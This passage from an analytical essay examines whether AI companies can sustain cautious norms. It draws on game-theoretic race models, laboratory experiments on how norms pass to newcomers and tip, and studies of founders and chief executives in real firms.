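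Staff who hide their doubts about a launch could mislead a chief executive, who may be hiding doubts too. Private preferences are hard to observe, so people can easily invoke them to explain a sudden change afterward but would struggle to use them to predict one. One easy measure would be to ask staff anonymously what they think and publish the answers to all of them. If 70% have doubts, publishing that figure instead of telling only the chief executive makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each doubter then has a reason to expect support.

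A change of leader can have a similar effect on what people expect. *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility* (2023) models a firm whose staff contribute to a common effort only if they expect others to. If nobody is contributing, a new leader who changes the culture can only help or make no difference. If people already contribute, the new leader might improve matters or might destroy the expectations that kept the effort going. This risk may be why organisations with strong cultures often promote leaders from within. The model also implies that a leader risks little by trying to replace a weak norm of dissent, but could lose a strong one by changing it.

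### Whether rivals will pace together

Granovetter preferred thresholds to game theory for crowds because game theory works poorly for many different people who act one after another. Game theory is better suited to a handful of companies watching each other. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace or to race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

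| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Each company does better by matching its rival, since pacing is worth 4 against 3 for racing if the rival paces, and racing is worth 2 against 0 for pacing if the rival races. This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt. If *x* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*x* on average and racing is worth 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing when *x* is two-thirds or more. Two leaders who each put the chance at 60% will both race, even though both would rather pace together and neither is greedy or careless.

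More rivals make this much harder. If pacing is worthwhile only when all four of a company's rivals pace, and they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to pace for the chance that all four do to reach two-thirds. At 80% each, that chance is only 41%. If one of the four could race without doing harm, about 71% each is enough. If the rivals' decisions are linked, so that all four leaders will follow the same signal, the signal need only be two-thirds likely to come. Relationships between leaders could therefore matter a lot, because a promise made in front of all five is more likely to move them together than a series of private assurances.

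If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now better whether the rival paces (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Reassurance no longer helps, because a leader who is certain that the rival will pace gets the highest reward by racing.

The two games differ in whether a company would race if it knew its rivals were holding back. Commentators often say that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI's builders as increasingly agreed that a slowdown may be necessary, though no lab can risk slowing down alone. That description fits both games, since a company that paces alone gets 0 in each. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the popular view that everyone would like to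 stop but can't because somebody else would build the technology anyway.

Some formal papers arrive at the prisoner's dilemma, though the result depends heavily on their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If safety work slows capability, both sides cut safety to the minimum. This follows almost directly from the payoff, which has no term for a disaster that hurts both. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also finds that everyone accelerates under its conditions, though all would prefer joint restraint, but it notes that the outcome of formal race models depends on their parameters. The game may also depend on the norm. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption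 of safe practices to the stag hunt. If that is right, companies might copy one another's safety testing fairly readily and still be unable to agree on how fast to advance capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive the game that firms play from the size of the danger instead of assuming a particular game. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

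The result depends on how the risk from racing compares with two cutoffs. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep pacing together indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1, pacing is stable but unlimited racing is not, because a leading firm gains from a short pause even if its rival never slows. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, and firms that care more about the distant future are more inclined to pace.

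In the middle range, a well-meaning leader can lose by slowing down alone, though not by much. In one example, the risk is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The firm's payoff is 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it paces until the rival catches up and then races.

Advocates could therefore need to persuade leaders of different things depending on the size of the risk. In the middle range, leaders already prefer joint pacing but need to believe that the others will do it, so trust and public promises are useful. If they think the risk is low, promises help little, and an advocate would have to change their estimate of the danger. In the invented payoffs, this estimate affects the reward for racing alone, which is 5 for a leader who thinks a lone winner would enjoy a great prize and 3 or less for one who thinks a lone racer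 could also cause a disaster. But one unpersuaded rival can be enough to prevent joint pacing. If one leader puts the reward at 5 and the other puts it at 3, the first races regardless, and the second, knowing this, races too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else. A leader's character could therefore matter somewhat, though shareholders may not share the leader's concern for those losses.

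### Repetition and checking

Rivals usually choose many times, and this can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies in the version with the reward of 5 choose every month, and each paces until it sees the other race, then races for ever. A company that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 for one month, then 2 instead of 4 in every later month. It does no better by cheating if it gives each month at least a third as much weight as the month before. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find in their own model that, when the risk is not too high, the threat of racing for ever can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to both firms as racing together.

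The threat works only if rivals find out in time. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, pacing is still slightly better than cheating when a company can race unnoticed for ten months, but not when it can do so for eleven. AI companies can have internal models well ahead of those they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between the two to their analysis. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. If the risk is low, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if the risk is high, pacing can survive any lag.

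The argument from repetition also depends on there being a later round. If a few months of secret racing could give one company a permanent advantage, its rivals' threat to race afterwards would do little to deter it.

In the coordination game, checking helps because a company that can see its rival pacing knows it is safe to pace too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, checking makes no difference unless the company can also respond to cheating, for example by resuming its own work before the rival has gained much.

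The time available to respond to a broken agreement may shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries rather than companies, with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down and needs 12 months to catch up. But both sides keep adding chips during a joint pause, with computing power doubling every six months. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement would need only 5.74 months to catch up. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both sides also carry out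 verified safety research during the pause, the limit is 25.5 months.

These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the exact months mean little, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Frontier companies in the same country probably resemble that case more than the original one, since they buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. They may also find it easier to monitor each other, because staff who change jobs know what their old employer was building. But leaders who agreed to a pause out of mutual trust would still need to improve their monitoring as it went on, even if nobody's intentions had changed.

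## Experiments on starting, passing on and changing norms

In the growth model, newcomers absorb part of a group's norm, and in the threshold model, a few determined people can prompt many others to act. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by giving small groups a norm and then replacing members, adding newcomers or planting people who refuse to conform.

### Passing a norm on to newcomers

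A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, though nobody can say exactly how far. When several people call out their estimates, they soon settle on a shared range. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to introduce a false norm and see how long it would last. Participants left to themselves put the movement at about 4 inches. In one version of the experiment, three members of a group of four were secretly the experimenters' accomplices and said 15 or 16 inches. After each series of estimates, called a generation, a real participant replaced one of the accomplices. Once the accomplices were gone, newcomers replaced the earlier participants one by one.

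The exaggeration persisted for several generations after the last plant left, but it shrank quickly and estimates eventually returned to normal. Jacobs and Campbell thought this was partly because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they were learning from. The growth model drifts similarly. Starting with more plants made no clear difference.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976) suspected that the planted norm had collapsed because it was so implausible. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, they repeated the experiment with groups of four male high-school students, using plants who gave estimates of either 9–15 inches or a much less believable 15–21 inches. They followed the groups for eight generations after the last plant left.

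| Share of all estimates inside the planted range | Planted 9–15 inches | Planted 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation with a plant | 97% | 79% |
| First generation without one | 91% | 63% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth generation without planted participants, nobody in the group had ever heard one. The more believable norm was still largely intact, while the other had almost disappeared. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the two norms is very large.

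If companies work similarly, a founding norm close to what recruits would do anyway could outlast everyone who knew the founders, but a more demanding norm might be lost the first time the staff turns over. Recruits at an AI company would probably default to what they did at their last employer, so a company much more cautious than the rest of the industry would have the most trouble passing its caution on.

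How long a norm lasts also depends on how much effort it takes to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which three people had to pick numbers that added up to a target without talking to each other. The experimenters taught some groups a complicated procedure and others an easy one, then replaced members one at a time. Groups dropped the complicated procedure by the fourth generation but kept the easy one for all 11 generations, even though other procedures were just as easy. Holding back a model is more like the complicated procedure, because it slows everybody's work. But staff may well think that caution is worth a delay, whereas the complicated procedure had no advantage to justify the extra effort.

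MacNeil and Sherif also give an example from outside the laboratory. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the American army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still used it. The army was taking in huge numbers of civilians, who had no such custom at home and could hope to become officers themselves.

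### Growing a group that already cooperates

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, studied cooperation that pays only if everyone takes part. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. The payoff rises by 20 cents for each point of the lowest number anyone chooses and falls by 10 cents for each point of the player's own number. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 90 cents, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 30 cents. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

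This is a stag hunt with more than two players. A player deciding between 7 and 1 does at least as well with 7, on average, if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is 50% or more. With one partner, a 50% chance is easy to believe. In a group of 12 whose members decide independently, each of the other 11 would have to be about 94% likely to choose 7. As this would suggest, by the fifth round of earlier experiments 86% of pairs had settled on 7, but in every group of eight or more somebody was choosing 1.

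Weber's five control groups began with 12 members, and the minimum fell to 1 in all of them. Another 12 groups started with two players and grew to 12, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of these, future members sat in the room before they joined and saw the minimum after every round, and everyone knew this. Five of the nine held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five held 7, the best possible outcome. In the other three groups, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. The minimum in all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

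So groups can stay cooperative while growing sixfold, but they often don't, even under conditions designed to help them. The sample is also small. In Weber's strictest test, which counts each group as one observation, such an advantage over the control groups would arise by chance just under 10% of the time.

Anthropic grew roughly fivefold in 21 months, a similar multiple to Weber's groups, but Weber's newcomers never outnumbered the people already there. In a company that more than doubles in a year, they do. Weber's newcomers had also watched what the group did, rather than hearing about it at an induction. A recruit to an AI company who has sat with colleagues in a meeting where someone delayed a launch has better grounds for expecting support than one who has only read that anyone can delay a launch.

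In a related experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide how fast to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and ended with 12-person groups at minimums of 6 and 7. Leaders may find it hard to see the need for slow growth until fast growth has done harm, and a real company can't easily go back to two people and start again.

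Some groups also formed expectations about growth itself. In one, the minimum happened to fall by 1 when people joined, and members began to lower their choices before each newcomer arrived. Staff who have heard that every start-up loses its culture as it grows might likewise give up on a norm because they expect others to.

Participants in these experiments could not choose their groups the way people choose their employers. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports a version of the game in which players could leave their group, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Most of the communities studied ended with large, fully cooperative groups. Small groups formed first and kept up their effort through occasional dips, and people who had doubted them at the start eventually joined. These results are more encouraging for growing companies than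 Weber's, although members in this version had a reason to want their group to grow.

### Getting a group out of a bad norm

Weber's method prevents a collapse but doesn't help a large group recover from one. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) studied what a new manager can do after a collapse. They set up 86 "firms", each with four employees who chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. Output depended on the lowest choice, and employees could see only their own effort and that minimum. For the first ten rounds, the bonus was low and the manager could do nothing. By the tenth round, 77 of the 86 firms had a minimum of zero.

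At a bonus of 6, an employee who moved from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points if anyone else stayed at zero and gained only 10 if everyone else moved too. Moving was therefore worthwhile only if each of the other three was at least about 94% likely to move. Raising the bonus to 14 would lower that figure to 71%, which is still a lot to expect after ten rounds of failure.

In 76 firms, a participant then took over as manager for up to 20 rounds. All these managers could change the bonus. Some could also send messages to their employees, and some could get replies.

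| What the manager could use | Average bonus | Average minimum effort | In Cleveland | In Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | 9.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Bonus and messages | 9.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Bonus, messages and replies | 9.9 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 16.9 |

Bonuses were similar in all three groups, so pay doesn't explain the differences in effort. The comparison is harder to interpret because most of the firms with one-way messages were in Cleveland and most of those with replies were in Barcelona. The groups rank in the same order within each city, but one-way messages hardly helped in Barcelona, where managers sent different kinds of messages and were more negative.

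Brandts and Cooper also estimated how each kind of message affected the manager's profit. Asking for more effort raised profit in that round by about 33%, as did drawing attention to the bonus. Explaining how everyone would benefit raised it by about 19%. Increasing the bonus by a point lowered profit slightly, because the extra effort didn't cover the cost. In their 2007 article, Brandts and Cooper likewise recommend a simple strategy of asking for high effort, pointing out the mutual benefit and implying that the pay is good.

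These estimates are less secure than the comparison in the table because managers chose their own words, and those who chose well may have been better managers in other ways. Brandts and Cooper did control for the firm's performance in the previous two rounds. Pay mattered too, since a higher bonus in the manager's first round had a lasting effect. Managers in the experiment could reward only the group's minimum, whereas a real chief executive can pay or promote particular people, which may be a far stronger incentive.

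Replies helped partly because employees gave useful advice. One told a manager to be more specific about what bonus each level of effort would earn, and another asked a silent manager to send some messages. Brandts and Cooper note that employees can also lead by example, but only if they can see one another's effort and not just the minimum. Some raise their effort a lot in the hope that others will follow, which works reasonably well.

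These results suggest that a chief executive who wants researchers to raise doubts before a launch should ask for it explicitly, explain why everyone would gain, let staff answer, and make sure others can see who speaks up. But the managers in this game asked for something that benefited every employee if everyone complied. The game provides little evidence about whether staff would accept a delay that might reduce the value of their shares.

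### How large a committed minority has to be

People without authority can also change a norm. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then added people who always used the same alternative name.

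This committed minority failed in the five groups where it made up less than 25%, and only about 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the other participants adopted the new name, and in some groups all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

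Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model in which people use the name their partners used most often in their last dozen or so encounters. A few people happen to meet members of the minority several times in a row and switch, which makes the new name slightly more common and others more likely to switch. Below the tipping point, converts mostly meet people using the old name and go back to it before converting anyone else. The model predicts a tipping point of about 24% in large populations with memories of that length. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays below half.

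Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model suggests that a bias towards the old convention would raise it only a little, but they didn't test this on people. Participants in the experiment had no reason to care which name the group adopted. At a company, some employees may prefer the existing norm because their promotion depends on it, and the experiment doesn't show how many committed colleagues it would take to change the norm in that case.

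Even if the figure did apply, a quarter of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 would be about 1,300 people, all willing to keep standing out despite the drawbacks. The seven founders are about 0.1% of the staff, but they have authority, which Centola's minority lacked, so the result doesn't apply to what they can do by giving orders or setting an example. The experiment does suggest that a few ordinary employees in a large company are unlikely to shift a convention by persistence alone.

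The required share also depends on what the norm is for. In Weber's game, even a committed group of 11 people out of 12 who always chose 7 would achieve nothing while the twelfth chose 1. If one company that keeps racing can spoil a joint slowdown, persuading a quarter of the industry's leaders, or even most of them, may leave the other companies no better off.

### Using the people whom others watch

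Centola's minority had no special connections. *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020) describes a much larger experiment, first published in 2016, on whether it helps to choose people whom others pay attention to. The experiment covered 24,191 students in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey during the 2012–13 school year. The researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to a programme against bullying and other conflict between students.

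The researchers first asked every student to name up to ten schoolmates they had chosen to spend time with in the past few weeks. In each of the 28 schools with the programme, an algorithm picked about 15% of the students, up to 64, balanced by sex and school year. The researchers then invited a random half of them to take part. There were 728 of these "seed" students, an average of 26 per school. Some were "social referents", meaning they were among the 10% of students their schoolmates named most often.

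The seeds chose which problems to tackle. They listed common kinds of conflict at their school, wrote slogans and put them on posters and online, according to *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which describes an Indonesian adaptation of the programme. The aim was to make the seeds the public face of opposition to conflict.

Paluck explains that referents matter because other students notice their behaviour more. In Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), she adds that adults asked to choose student leaders usually pick the "good" kids, while the survey also identified students in the middle of the school's conflicts. Similarly, asking researchers at a company whose judgement they look to before a launch could produce a list with few executives or safety team members, which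 fits Wentworth's view that official leaders are not always the people who matter.

In a published *Correction*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) lowered the estimated fall in conflict reports from the 30% in the university's headline to 25%. They also noted that the overall effect remained statistically insignificant, which means chance could account for it. Records of conflict were available for only 49 of the 56 schools, which made an effect harder to detect.

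The evidence that referents changed attitudes is better than the evidence that they reduced conflict. *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that taking part made a student 14 percentage points more likely to wear an anti-conflict wristband and 7 points more likely to talk about conflict. The estimated effect on the number of conflict cases was zero. For students who could not be chosen themselves, having their closest eligible friend in the programme had small effects on wristbands and talk, and these may have been due to chance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also estimated that if more of the referents took part, awareness would tend to rise but conflict would not fall.

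Comparing participants with other students would miss any improvement that reached a whole school equally, and the margin of error is wide enough to hide a fairly large change in conflict. Still, wearing a wristband is easier than walking away from a fight. If a leader enlists a company's most admired researchers, everyone might soon be talking about safety without delaying any launches. Counting the launches that staff held back would be a better measure than surveying their attitudes.

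A company may not need a full survey to find influential people, because people whom others name as friends tend to have more connections than average. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, the protocol for a health trial in rural Honduras, reports that in the team's earlier work it may have been more effective to approach friends of randomly chosen people than the chosen people themselves.

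### Stakes, time and rivals

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In a round of Weber's game, a player could end up at most 60 cents worse off than by choosing 1. The small stakes alone are not a reason to dismiss the results, because multiplying every payment by a million would not change how likely the others must be to cooperate before a player should join them, at least for someone who cares only about average winnings. That depends on the ratio of the loss from acting alone to the gain from acting together. In Weber's game the two are equal, so the player needs a 50% chance that everyone else will cooperate. If the loss were ten times the gain, the player would need a 91% chance. A researcher who could lose a job by objecting alone, and who would get only a small share of the benefit if the objection succeeded, is probably closer to the second case.

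The experiments were also short. Brandts and Cooper's sessions typically lasted about 90 minutes, and even the school programme ran for only one year. Nobody had time to build a reputation, get promoted for ignoring a norm or become loyal enough to follow one even when it hurt them. Those pressures work in different directions, so it's unclear whether the short duration makes the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. But it does make a "generation" of 30 estimates a poor guide to how many years a norm would last at a company.

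The lack of outside rivals in Weber's game is a more serious limitation for norms of caution. A group that reached 7 kept its earnings whatever other groups did, but a company that delays a model may lose business to competitors. Competition need not weaken every norm. Weber cites a 2002 experiment on competition between groups as one of the few in which changed incentives improved coordination among seven or eight players. At an AI company, though, competition may well encourage people to work harder at releasing a model first.

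## Studies of founders and leaders in real companies

Unlike the experiments, studies of real companies involve careers, competitors and enough years for a norm to fade. But founders and chief executives aren't randomly assigned to companies, so it is much harder to tell what caused what.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe began this line of research with a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*. He noticed that organisations of the same kind tend to appear around the same time, take a form that suits the period, and keep it long afterwards. The building trade, for instance, took shape before the factory, and in the middle of the twentieth century it still left skilled craftsmen to plan much of the work. Later researchers called this persistence imprinting, after the way a gosling attaches to whatever it sees first.

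Stinchcombe thought an organization's early form might last because it was still the best way to do the job, because it had no competition, or because tradition and vested interests protected it. People who say that founders have a lasting influence on a company usually mean that tradition preserves what the founders started. But a company that is still cautious after 20 years out of tradition would look much the same from outside as one that is cautious because its customers pay extra for it. The second company would stop being cautious if it lost those customers.

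### Five blueprints for a start-up

The most thorough test of imprinting is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the project recruited 173 firms, most of which were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. The firms made computers, software, network equipment, semiconductors and medical technology. In 1996 the median firm had 89 employees and the largest had 2,042, according to MIT Sloan School of Management's course slides on the project, *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*.

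Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model, if any, they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive what model they had in mind now. Researchers then sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm (pay, interesting work or a sense of belonging), whom the firm should hire (people with the right skills, long-term potential or a good fit with the firm), and what would keep employees' work on track (colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss). A founder's answers on these three points make up the founder's employment blueprint.

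Most of the clear answers fell into five of the 36 possible combinations. The counts below come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which had usable interviews from 156 firms.

| Blueprint | What keeps staff | Whom to hire | What controls their work | Founders | Same blueprint under the current chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
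| Engineering | Interesting work | Skilled people | Colleagues | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging | People who fit in | Colleagues | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skilled people | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skilled people | The boss | 5 | 3 |
| Other | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

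One commitment founder wanted "the kind of company where people would only leave when they retire", while an autocratic founder described employment as "You work, you get paid."

A blueprint includes a policy on selection and often one on socialisation. In the growth model, these policies largely determine how long a norm lasts. Norms also matter more in a commitment company, which depends on what colleagues expect of one another, than in one run by an autocrat, who can check each piece of work in person.

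The founder and the current chief executive had the same type of blueprint at 94 of the 156 firms, or 60%. That figure overstates how well blueprints lasted, because a firm classed as "other" could change a good deal and still count as having the same type. About half the firms had changed on at least one of the three dimensions, and the typical firm was only about six years old when the researchers first visited. Many of the firms that changed became more bureaucratic. Eight founders had a bureaucratic blueprint, compared with 26 of the current chief executives.

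Blueprints were much more likely to last where a founder was still in charge. Baron and colleagues found that the blueprint had not changed on any dimension at 64% of those firms, compared with 24% of firms with a chief executive who was not a founder. Founders may well have preserved their own ideas, but boards may have replaced founders because they already wanted change. A founder who was still chief executive may also have answered both sets of questions, and the present may have influenced their memory of the early days.

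### Why growth strains some blueprints

The project's report on its first 100 firms, *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, found the star and commitment blueprints less stable than the engineering one. In the larger sample, the star blueprint was only slightly less stable than engineering, lasting at 6 of 13 firms compared with 25 of 49, and commitment was the most durable of the five. With so few firms, one or two changes of blueprint would alter this ranking.

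There are still good reasons to expect growth to strain both kinds of company. A star company hires exceptional people, often through the founder's contacts, and leaves them alone to do their work. As the company grows, the stars come to depend on salespeople, administrators and others who don't have the same privileges and may resent them. A commitment company works more like a family with the founder at its head, which is hard to keep up once the founder no longer knows everyone.

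Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), a writer for Stanford's business school, that bureaucratic and autocratic methods work better in larger companies, but that switching to them is dangerous for a company founded on a star or commitment blueprint. Interviews with founders and chief executives suggested that investors sometimes pushed for tighter control, especially when money was short.

### Changing the blueprint and changing the leader

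Hannan and colleagues compared that risk with the risk of replacing the chief executive. By mid-2001, 28 of the 154 firms they could analyse had failed, meaning they had closed, vanished or sold themselves on poor terms. The table compares firms that had made each change with firms that had made neither, after adjusting for industry, revenue, venture capital and the state of the market.

| Change since the founding | Firms | Risk of failure | Monthly growth in market value after listing |
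|---|---|---|---|
| New blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times as high | 5% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times as high | 1% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |

By these estimates, changing the blueprint was dangerous whether or not the leader was also replaced, while replacing only the leader did little harm. Neither change clearly affected a firm's chance of going public.

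The result for blueprints is stronger than the result for leaders. Only 18 firms had brought in an outsider without changing the blueprint, so the margin of error around the figure of 0.9 is wide enough to include a risk about four times as high as normal. That would be worse than the estimated effect of a new blueprint. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a change of leader is harmless.

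The estimated losses in market value are based on just 42 firms that went public after the researchers first visited. Hannan and colleagues calculate that, with a gap of 5% a month, a firm that kept its blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much after three years as a similar firm that changed its blueprint. Their equation implies that such gaps close slightly each month, which lowers the ratio to about 3.6. That is still a very large effect for a change in how a company manages its staff, and perhaps too large to take literally.

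Firms may also change their blueprints because they are already in trouble. Hannan and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting only failures that came after the interviews, but problems that began earlier could have caused both the change and the failure. Their best evidence against this is that firms with changed blueprints were worth about as much as others on their first day of trading and fell behind only later. Investors should have noticed if these firms had already been weaker.

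Survivorship bias is harder to deal with. The project could study only firms that had reached ten employees and were still operating when the researchers arrived, so it missed start-ups that failed early because their founders stuck to bad blueprints. The results probably exaggerate the benefits of keeping to the founder's plan, because the firms in the sample had blueprints good enough to get them that far.

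The commitment blueprint seems to have done best. No firm founded on it failed, and at any given time such firms were about three times as likely to go public as firms founded on the engineering blueprint. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* points out that one might have expected star or engineering firms to do better, since technical talent mattered so much in Silicon Valley. But only 11 firms began with a commitment blueprint, and at the average failure rate, 11 randomly chosen firms would have had about a one-in-nine chance of all surviving.

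### Who leaves when the blueprint changes

Baron and colleagues also looked at staff turnover, which explains some of the damage and is closer to the subject of norms. In their simplest estimate, annual turnover was about 14 percentage points higher at a firm that had changed its blueprint on all three dimensions than at a firm that had changed nothing. That difference is more than the average firm's entire turnover, which was 13% a year. (They give the difference as about 4 points, but they had estimated the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two roots instead of squaring each root first.)

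The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years at the company was about 5 points lower, and the share who had arrived in the past six months was about 5 points higher, even after allowing for recent turnover. Baron and colleagues had also considered the possibility that recent recruits would leave instead, because the company was no longer what they had expected. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers knew how long the remaining staff had been there but not who had left.

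Leaders can change a norm more easily when long-serving employees leave, because the people most likely to defend the old norm are no longer there to teach it to newcomers. But firms with higher turnover had slower revenue growth over the next two years, although only 54 firms had the data for that comparison.

Replacing the chief executive also went with higher turnover, but the link largely disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes in the blueprint. Employees seem to have minded the new rules more than the new boss. There was some sign that changing the blueprint drove out more people when the first chief executive was still in charge, though that result could be due to chance. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who breaks the original understanding and stays on is a constant reminder of it, whereas people expect a newcomer to do things differently. In the later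 figures on market value, a new blueprint similarly did slightly less damage if it came with a new leader. If the pattern is real, founders may provoke the most resentment when they change a norm, even though they have the most authority to change it.

### When the founders have gone

The Stanford researchers mostly saw companies in their first decade. Two later studies follow the process more closely. In *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture, a business with a charitable purpose, whose founders left soon after they set it up. The staff kept the original values going, and the venture then added new values in layers on top of them. They found that the original values remained, but that their purpose and the way they were expressed changed over time.

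A founding norm can survive only in part. A company might still hold the safety reviews its founders introduced, with the same name and the same people, long after the reviews stopped delaying launches.

Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, covers a much longer period. He used the archives of Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, from 1846 to 1990 to study how the ideas of its founder and his business partner became lasting features of the company. The two men achieved this through early decisions, teaching and setting an example. That fits Weber's experiments, in which it helped if newcomers had watched the group first. But the partner, the physicist Ernst Abbe, also put the company under the ownership of a foundation and wrote detailed statutes for it, including rules on pay and working hours. Some of what lasted at Zeiss was therefore a legal duty, which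 can remain in force even after everyone has stopped believing in it.

Each study covers a single organisation, so they show ways an imprint can persist but not how often one does. Historians are also more likely to find a full archive at a company that lasted 144 years than at a shorter-lived one.

### How much a hired chief executive matters

Large companies replace their chief executives regularly, so researchers can compare the same company under different leaders. In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor did this with 20 years of accounts from 167 American corporations. A company's industry and its lasting characteristics accounted for about half of the variation in profit margins, and its chief executive accounted for about 14.5%.

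That sounds modest, and some of it must be luck. Suppose a company's profit goes up and down at random for 15 years, under three chief executives who serve five years each and have no effect on it. One will happen to get better years than the others. On average, the differences between the three will appear to explain 2/14, or about 14%, of the variation. Real profits also tend to stay high or low for several years at a time, so luck alone would make chief executives appear to explain even more.

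Researchers still disagree about how much of the measured effect is luck. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of it was luck. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better statistical method showed an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza repeated his claim the same year.

Profit is a poor measure of whether leaders change norms, since a leader could make a company more cautious without making it richer. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied companies' conduct more directly in *Managing with Style* (2003). They followed about 500 senior managers who had worked at more than one large American company. Some borrowed heavily wherever they went and others kept acquiring companies, so managers seemed to take a personal style with them.

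But boards know about that kind of record when they hire a chief executive. In 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired at the usual age, when the board was probably not seeking a change of direction. The companies' investment and borrowing policies changed no more after these departures than at other times. This suggests that a new chief executive often carries out a change the board had already chosen.

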